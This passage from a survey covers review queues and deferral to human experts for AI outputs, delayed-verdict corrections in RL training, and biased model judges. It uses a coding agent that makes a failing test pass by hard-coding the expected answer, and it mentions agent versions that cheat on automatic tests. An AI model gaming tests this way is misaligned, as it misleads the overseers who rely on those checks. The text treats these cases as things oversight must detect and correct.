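In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the algorithm has no labels for videos and keeps them by default. Text posts last for 10,000 periods and videos for 1,000. Both take equally long to review. With the usual β of about 0.007, the optimistic rule lets at least 35 text posts wait, but no more than eight videos, even at the highest possible value of r. More text posts arrive than the reviewers can handle, so the text queue stays near its limit. The scheduler always picks the longer queue, so no video reaches a reviewer.

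Each period, the algorithm loses about 360 more than if it removed the videos. A single label would probably have changed its decision, since 95% of videos are harmful. The optimistic rule counts only what a review would save on the post itself, which is less for a video than for a text post, even on the most optimistic estimate. It leaves out how much a label on one video would improve the decisions on thousands of later ones.

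### A reserved place for informative posts

The learning version, OLBACID, adds a separate queue with room for one post. A new post enters this queue if it is empty and the sign of the average cost for the post's type is still uncertain, meaning that the confidence interval for the average extends beyond a small tolerance on both sides of zero. Reviewers always take the post in this queue first. The optimistic version of BACID handles all other posts.

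The limit of one post keeps the search for labels from using up the reviewers' time when many types are new. In the example, about 85 video labels would narrow the confidence interval enough to exclude zero, and the reserved place could supply them within a few hundred periods.

In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic algorithm reviewed no videos, while OLBACID soon learned that they were harmful, and its regret was lower. The reserved place helped most when videos had an intermediate lifetime. When their lifetime was very short, keeping a harmful video did little damage, and when it was close to that of text posts, the optimistic algorithm began to review videos without a reserved place.

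Learning adds about Kℓ_max/√T to the average regret bound, ignoring logarithms, plus terms that shrink faster with the number of periods, T. With few types, the √ℓ_max rate dominates once a run lasts about ℓ_max^1.5 periods, even if some types are exactly on the borderline. For lifetimes of 10,000, that is about a million periods, ten times as long as the simulation.

A real platform may describe posts by hundreds of features, which creates a huge number of types. Almost no waiting posts would then share a type with a new post, so BACID would admit too many. A further version, COLBACID, groups types with similar review times and counts all waiting posts in the same group. It also estimates costs with a linear model of the features, so a label on one type helps estimate the costs of others. Its guarantee depends on the number of groups and features instead of the number of types.

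### When to pass on a language model's answer

Saketos and colleagues studied a system in which a language model answers each query and an expert can replace the answer. The system receives a confidence level for the answer, then either accepts the answer or defers, meaning it sends the query to the expert. The expert's reply shows whether the model was right.

In the experiments, the model answered each question 20 times. The system took the most common answer and used its count as the confidence level. This gives K = 21 levels, including one for questions where the system could not extract any answer. Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model can make the same mistake 20 times. The system therefore has to learn the accuracy h of each level from the expert's replies.

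There are three costs:

- c_e for each wrong answer that the system accepts
- c_exp for each query it defers
- c_hold for each query in the queue, in every round

Accepting an answer has an expected cost of c_e × (1 − h). Deferring costs M, which is c_exp plus the expected increase in all future costs from having one more query in the queue. The system should defer if c_e(1 − h) > M, or equivalently if

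h < 1 − M/c_e.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10. If M is 3, the system defers answers that are less than 70% likely to be right. If a backlog raises M to 6, the threshold falls to 40%. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected loss of 4, so the system would defer it when the queue is short but accept it when the queue is long.

M includes the effect on later queries, which may wait longer or find the queue full. The system calculates M by working backwards from the last round, as in the dynamic programming method for clinical trials. Saketos and colleagues proved that M never falls as the queue grows, so for each confidence level there is a queue length at which the system stops deferring.

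M is greater than c_exp even when the queue is empty, unless the expert replies at once. In the main experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finished a query in 35% of rounds. A query deferred to an empty queue in the last round waits for 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.9 further rounds on average, which adds about 0.06 to the review cost of 0.25. The threshold is then 69%, the highest that the best policy ever uses.

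### Staying pessimistic until the labels arrive

The algorithm, KL-PBD, applies this rule using a lower confidence bound on each level's accuracy. The bound is the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the labels received so far, or zero if there are none. It uses the same kind of margin as KL-UCB, which an earlier section mentioned for rare conversions.

| Labels received, 80% of them "correct" | Lower bound on accuracy over 100,000 rounds |
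|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

An ordinary bandit algorithm explores by being optimistic about arms it has hardly tried. Here the algorithm learns only when it defers, so it has to be pessimistic about the language model. If a level's observed accuracy stays at 80%, KL-PBD needs about 540 labels before it accepts answers at that level with a threshold of 70%, but only about 42 with a threshold of 40%.

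This is optimism about the value of a review, which was not enough for moderation. One difference is that a label on a post also helps the platform decide whether to keep or remove similar posts. The language model's answers do not change, so a label can only help the system decide whether to defer. Another difference is that deferred queries can't be passed over forever in favour of another type, because KL-PBD does not control the order of review, and in the experiments the experts took queries in order of arrival.

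Pessimism matters because one early label can mislead a greedy version that uses the observed accuracy. If a level's true accuracy is 30%, its first label has a 30% chance of being "correct". When that happens, the estimated accuracy is 100%, so the system accepts all further answers at that level and gets no more labels there, except for queries already in the queue. In one experiment with 100 runs, the greedy version's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending mainly on luck with the early labels.

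If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the thresholds, KL-PBD's regret is at most of order K log T / γ. Without this condition, it is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that neither rate can be improved in general, apart from logarithmic factors in the second.

Saketos and colleagues simulated the algorithm without queueing for 200,000 rounds, with each of ten levels 8 percentage points above or below the threshold. The algorithm needs about 1,150 labels to accept a level above the threshold, and each unnecessary review loses 0.08, so the loss is about 92 per level. For the five levels above the threshold, that makes 460, close to the measured regret of 439. Regret was highest, at about 1,600, when the levels were 2 points from the threshold. At a quarter of a point it was only 250, because a wrong decision then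 loses little.

### Results on mathematics and medical questions

The main experiments used GSM8K (mathematical word problems), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Small Qwen models generated the answers, and the datasets' answer keys took the place of the expert. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of 100,000 queries. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so a regret of 100 is equivalent to 100 extra wrong answers.

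| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy version | Trusts the agreement score | Ignores the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 4,985 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 5,248 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 21,540 |
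| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,832 |

KL-PBD+ uses narrower confidence margins and cut the regret by up to three quarters, though the theorems cover only the original.

Trusting the score means treating 60% agreement as 60% accuracy. This worked fairly well in mathematics, where it had lower regret than KL-PBD in two of the four cases. On the medical questions, accuracy hardly varied with agreement below 100%. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The error from trusting the score also never goes away, so the method's regret grows in proportion to the number of queries. When Saketos and colleagues increased the number of queries tenfold, KL-PBD's regret grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4.

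The largest losses came from ignoring the queue. The algorithm in the last column uses the same margins as KL-PBD+ but sets M to c_exp, so it keeps deferring until the queue is full. A full queue held eight queries, which added 8 × 0.03 = 0.24 to the loss per round, or 24,000 over the whole run. The long queue helped very little because the experts could still finish only 35 queries in every 100 rounds. GSM8K with the larger model was the exception, since that model was right 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert.

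Saketos and colleagues also varied the experts' speed on the medical questions, with 50,000 queries to the larger model. When every review finished before the next query, KL-PBD+ and its counterpart without the queue both had a regret of 42. When the experts finished a query in only 20% of rounds, KL-PBD+ had a regret of 36 and its counterpart had a regret of 8,605.

A policy with low regret can still give poor answers, because regret compares it with the best possible policy, which is also limited by slow experts. In a separate simulation, the language model alone was right 68% of the time. KL-PBD raised this to 77% when the experts could finish a query in 20% of rounds, and to 99% when they could review every query at once.

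The same rule could decide which agent runs an expert sees. In the earlier example with two automatic tests, suppose the team gives each run the verdict that experts most often gave to runs with the same test results. That verdict is correct for 90% of the runs that pass both tests or neither, but for only 50% or 70% of the runs that pass just one, depending on which one. With a threshold of 80%, the expert would see only the runs that pass just one test, which are 38% of the total if the team uses all five versions equally. The team should still send the expert a random sample of the runs that pass both tests, because without new labels on those runs it would not notice a version that cheats on the tests.

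### Two benchmarks for regret

The regret figures for BACID and KL-PBD are not comparable. Saketos and colleagues compare KL-PBD with the best policy that knows every level's accuracy but faces the same queue, so its regret is the total loss from having to learn those accuracies.

Lykouris and Weng use a stricter benchmark, in which every admitted post is reviewed immediately. No real policy can achieve this, so BACID has regret even when it knows all the cost distributions. They also report regret per period rather than in total. A constant regret of √(Kℓ_max) per period adds up to a total proportional to T, whereas KL-PBD's total grows at most roughly as √T.

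Lykouris and Weng's benchmark has to handle changing arrivals and capacity, which KL-PBD's model does not include. If all the posts arrived in January and all the reviewers worked in June, a benchmark that compared only yearly totals would count every post as reviewed, even if each post stayed on the platform for only a week. They therefore divide time into windows of at most w periods and require enough capacity within each window. BACID's bound grows to about w√(Kℓ_max), so it is most informative when capacity roughly keeps pace with arrivals over short periods.

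Both models assume that the AI system's accuracy on a given type or level stays fixed. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) considers accuracy that drifts. It proposes a review threshold that can let the queue absorb extra cases during drift. It also finds that when arrivals and drift exceed a certain limit, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

### If the experts are sometimes wrong

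Both papers assume that experts are always right, which is hard to accept because reviewers of agent runs disagree with each other. In the example where the penalty for an error is 10 and M is 3, suppose an expert gives a wrong answer 9.2% of the time, the error rate estimated earlier from OSReward, and misjudges the model's answers equally often.

Deferring a query now has an expected cost of 3 + 0.92 = 3.92, so the system should defer only answers with less than 61% accuracy. But KL-PBD would still use a threshold of 70%. The labels would also make good answers look worse, so a true accuracy of 74.5% would appear as 70%. Even with unlimited labels, the system would defer every answer with a true accuracy below 74.5%, filling the queue with queries on which the expert improves too little to justify deferral.

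Errors that the expert and the model share are more dangerous. If half of the answers at some level are right and the experts mark a fifth of the wrong ones as right, the accuracy measured from the labels is 60%. With a threshold of 55%, the system would eventually accept all of these answers and stop sending them for review.

Correcting for such errors requires correct labels from another source. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, note that methods for learning when to defer often need either human predictions for every case or correct labels that do not come from the same reviewers, and that both are often unavailable. Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open problem, including how to assign posts to reviewers with different skills. A review team could have a senior expert recheck a random 5% of verdicts, but if that expert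 works on the same queue, the rechecks take up two or three of the 48 daily reviews.

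## Training a model while slow judgments are outstanding

So far, each agent version has stayed the same while the team waited for verdicts on it. If the team is training the model behind an agent, every late verdict describes a model that has since changed. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and each update to its weights makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the team updates the model every ten minutes, an expert's verdict that takes six days arrives 864 updates late.

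If the team also has a fast score, such as an automatic test result or a small model judge's rating, it can train the model on that score while it waits for the slow judgment. The slow judgment may later show that the fast score was wrong. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) points out that if training then drops the late judgment, the mistake stays in the model.

Describing Raj's remedy requires three standard terms. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible action in each situation. The advantage of an action is its score minus the score the system predicted, and training makes an action with a positive advantage more likely. The importance ratio of an old action is its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model took it.

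### Correcting one update

Retroactive Advantage Correction (RAC) keeps a queue of pending judgments. When one arrives, the system calculates

correction = gain × age weight × capped importance ratio × (slow score − fast score)

and adds it to the advantage in the next update. The cap keeps the ratio at or below 1. The gain is normally 1, and the age weight is exp(−delay/1000), with the delay counted in updates.

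Suppose a coding agent can make a failing test pass either by repairing the program or by a shortcut, writing the expected answer into the code. It takes the shortcut when the two are equally likely. The test passes, so the fast score is 1. Twenty updates later, an expert fails the run, so the slow score is 0. By then the model takes the shortcut only 40% of the time, which makes the ratio 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The age weight is 0.98, and the correction is

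1 × 0.98 × 0.8 × (0 − 1) = −0.78.

In the next batch, the agent takes the shortcut again and passes the test, which gives the shortcut an advantage of 0.3. The correction lowers this to −0.48. In the simplest training rule, with a step size of 1, an update changes an action's log-odds by its advantage times (1 − its probability). The shortcut's probability therefore falls from 40% to 33%, whereas it would rise to 44% without the correction.

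The test still gives full marks to runs that use the shortcut, so each new one can raise the shortcut's probability again until the expert's verdict on that run arrives.

### When the corrections add up

Raj proved that the corrections add up, on average, to the total difference between the slow and fast scores if three conditions hold:

- Every judgment eventually counts in full, so the gain times the age weight averages 1, with a missing judgment counting as 0.
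- For each action in each situation, the capped ratio averages 1.
- For a given action and situation, the ratio is unrelated to the difference between the scores.

If 15% of judgments never arrive, the corrections cover at most 85% of the difference. The age weight also causes a shortfall, which is 2% after 20 updates. If every judgment takes equally long, the team can remove this shortfall by raising the gain. After 864 updates the age weight is 0.42, so the gain would have to be about 2.4.

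Capping the ratio at 1 breaks the second condition as soon as the policy changes. Making one action more likely makes another less likely, so some ratios fall below 1, and the cap prevents higher ratios from bringing the average back to 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 for the shortcut and 1.2, capped to 1, for the repair, so the average over the original choices is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. Raj shows that the average always falls short of 1 by the amount of probability that has moved between actions, here 10%. If only the shortcut needs correcting, the correction is 20% too small.

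Removing the cap would not satisfy the condition either. The ratios would average 1 across the two actions, but the condition applies to each action separately, and the shortcut's ratio would still be 0.8. The result is therefore exact if the model has not changed and approximate if it has changed a little.

The proof also assumes that the delay is unrelated to the result. If failures take longer to review than passes, their corrections arrive later, when they get a lower age weight and the model has had more time to change. The system would then correct undeserved passes less fully than undeserved failures.

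### The small experiment and a check on real scores

Raj tested RAC on an artificial problem with three states, two actions and a known best policy. The fast score was noisy, and two slow sources returned the correct score after 25 updates on average. The table gives the bias, Raj's term for the distance between the learned policy and the best one.

| Method | Bias | Reduction (95% interval) | Running time |
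|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the fast score | 0.045 | – | 1 |
| Wait for the slow scores | 0.0017 | 27.1 times (20.3 to 98.7) | 26 |
| RAC | 0.0009 | 47.9 times (20.9 to 151.3) | 1 |

RAC clearly saves time, but the intervals overlap so much that it may be no more accurate than waiting. When Raj removed the age weight, the reduction fell to 27.1 times, the same as for waiting. RAC's whole lead therefore comes from slightly discounting the late scores, which should add bias according to Raj's own theorem. The lead may be peculiar to this problem.

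The gains were smaller in other tests. Over five random problems of the same size, the average reduction was 17.9-fold, and with 20 states and eight actions it was 4.7-fold. The shape of the delay distribution made little difference. For five distributions with an average delay of about 20 updates, the reduction stayed between 9.3-fold and 9.5-fold, though Raj cut off all delays at 200.

None of these experiments tested the importance ratio, because Raj fixed it at 1. They show that adding late scores can work when changes to the model do not matter, which is the easier part of the problem.

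Raj also tested RAC on 500 answers from a fixed language model. A trained reward model supplied the slow score. The fast score came from a scoring layer with random weights and had a correlation of −0.53 with the slow score. With a fixed delay of five steps, RAC cut the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. With two kinds of random delay, the factors were 0.96 and 1.02, so the error barely changed.

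The set-up probably explains much of this, because the correction for one answer went into the advantage of whichever answer was current when the slow score arrived. That can fix a fast score that is too high or too low overall, but it can't show which answers were good. Raj's theorem doesn't address this problem, because it covers only the sum of the corrections. In the shortcut example, the correction worked because the agent repeated the same action. A team training on varied tasks would need to store each run and apply the correction to the actions in it.

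Raj did not test RAC in full language-model training, and names this as the next step.

### Limiting how stale the data may be

Asynchronous training has a different kind of delay. Some machines generate runs with a copy of the model while others update the model, so a run may come from a copy that is several updates behind. According to Raj, two such systems from 2025, AReaL and Asynchronous RLHF, limit how far behind the copies may fall.

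A limit like this works if the score is ready when the run ends. If an expert's verdict arrives 864 updates late, a limit of eight updates, for example, would either exclude the verdict or make training wait for it. In Raj's experiment, waiting an average of 25 updates made training take 26 times as long, and by the same arithmetic a wait of 864 would make it take 865 times as long. A team could combine the two methods by limiting the age of runs for the fast score and using RAC for the slow one.

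Long runs make late corrections harder. If each action in a 121-step run has become 1% less likely, the whole run is only 0.99^121 ≈ 30% as likely as before. Raj's ratio covers one action at a time, which avoids this shrinkage but ignores how rarely the new model would reach the later steps.

When verdicts take days, a team may do better to use them to choose among saved copies of the model. Those copies don't change while the team waits, so the methods for comparing agent versions apply directly.

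### Choosing comparisons for a biased judge

Until a slow judgment arrives, the model learns from the fast score alone, and most training runs may never get a slow judgment. The earlier condition that a signal should mean the same for every version is also harder to meet in training, because training favours anything that raises the fast score. The quality of the fast score therefore matters even if the team corrects the score later.

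A common fast signal is a model judge that says which of two answers is better. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, studied how to choose the comparisons such a judge labels, so that a small, separate sample of human labels can correct its biases. They model human preferences as in the dueling bandits described earlier, with the log-odds of preferring A equal to the quality difference × θ. For the judge, they add a bias term:

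log-odds of the judge preferring A = quality difference × θ + bias feature × a.

They estimate θ and a together. In practice, θ has several components.

Suppose the judge is biased toward long answers and the difference in quality is the same in every comparison. If the better answer is always longer, we can't tell from the judge's choices whether it responds to quality or length. If the better answer is longer in nine of ten comparisons, the correlation between quality and length is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the apparent information about quality remains after allowing for the bias. If the better answer is longer half the time, all of the information remains. Du and colleagues' method picks the comparisons with the most remaining information, giving priority to errors that would change the trained model's behaviour.

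The experiment used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, with 17 judges, 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The new method had 29.1% lower regret than a matched method that used the same data and the same final correction but ignored bias when choosing comparisons. Regret was measured against a reference model of human preferences fitted to separate data.

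The new method barely improved agreement with people. On held-out comparisons, it predicted the human choice 58.27% of the time, compared with 58.21% for the matched method and 58.22% for comparisons chosen at random. The regret figure can improve without much change in accuracy, because better probabilities often leave the predicted winner the same. But a team that needs a judge to pick the right answer would gain almost nothing from the new method here.

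The method also depends on knowing the judge's biases. Du and colleagues learned these from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in the budgets. In a simulation with a quarter as many historical observations as new judge labels, their method did worse than the matched method. With equal numbers of each, the two methods performed about the same. A new review team would probably have too little historical data to benefit.

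### Judging work that has no test

Model judges do better when there is something definite to check. The best judge in AgentHorizon reached 80.9% balanced accuracy on the harder computer tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, where the only standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

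Even the 60% may be partly luck. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard error of about 5 points, so if all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which suggests some real ability. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents, so greater general ability does not guarantee better judgment of these proposals.

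If the 60% is accurate, a judge's label is 10 points better than a coin toss and a researcher's is 27. About (27/10)² ≈ 7 judge labels on different pairs would then carry as much information as one researcher's label, if their errors are independent. Asking the same judge about one pair seven times would not provide that much information.

The human figure of 77% describes only clear cases, and during training a judge would also meet unclear ones. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments they made with strong confidence. The benchmark then kept only pairs of proposals with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

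In *TASTE*, researchers spent about six minutes alone on each proposal and another four discussing it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A slower, better-informed human review might disagree with both.

Two of the judges' weaknesses look easier to reduce. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, so a training system should average the probabilities from both orders, as Baig and colleagues did. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

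### Asking the expert about decisions

A team can also use the waiting time to decide where an expert's help would matter most. *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) looks for single decisions that change how a run ends. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the system groups the moments when different runs were in the same state. It then scores the decision made in that state by the mutual information between the action taken and the final outcome.

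Suppose four runs take action A and four take action B. If every A run ends in one outcome and every B run in another, the score is 1 bit. If three of the four A runs end in the first outcome and three of the four B runs in the second, it is 0.19 bits. If all eight end the same way, it is zero. Both outcomes can be failures, as long as they differ. The system can calculate the score without any verdicts, so a team could use it while all of them are outstanding.

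SynAct uses expert feedback without changing the model's weights. It makes one expert call per iteration, covering a batch of top-scoring decisions with at most one from each task. The expert writes a rule of two to four lines and describes the mistake the rule prevents. When the agent later fails a task, it checks its run for that mistake and, if the mistake is there, retries once with the rule.

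Liu and colleagues tested four models on four sets of tasks, including database queries and customer service. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one iteration and 11.7 points at the best iteration. The second figure is probably too high, because it is based on the highest of several noisy results.

Which decisions were selected mattered less than one would expect from the method. In an early comparison, selecting by mutual information gained 12.5 points and selecting at random gained 8.2. Under the final protocol, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between the gains of four ways of selecting decisions after one iteration. Most of the benefit seems to come from the expert's rule and from applying it selectively. When the agent used the rule on every database task, 32 to 36 successes turned into failures.

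Selective use prevented all of those losses, but only because the benchmark showed immediately whether the first attempt had succeeded. A team that waits six days for verdicts would not know which runs not to retry. It would have to rely on an automatic test or the agent's own check, and either could mistakenly trigger a retry after a success.

The expert was also a model, Claude Opus, so the results do not measure how much human time the method would take. One call can involve a lot of reading. In one setting, the selected decisions came from 49 tasks, and a person spending five minutes on each task would need about four hours to review them.
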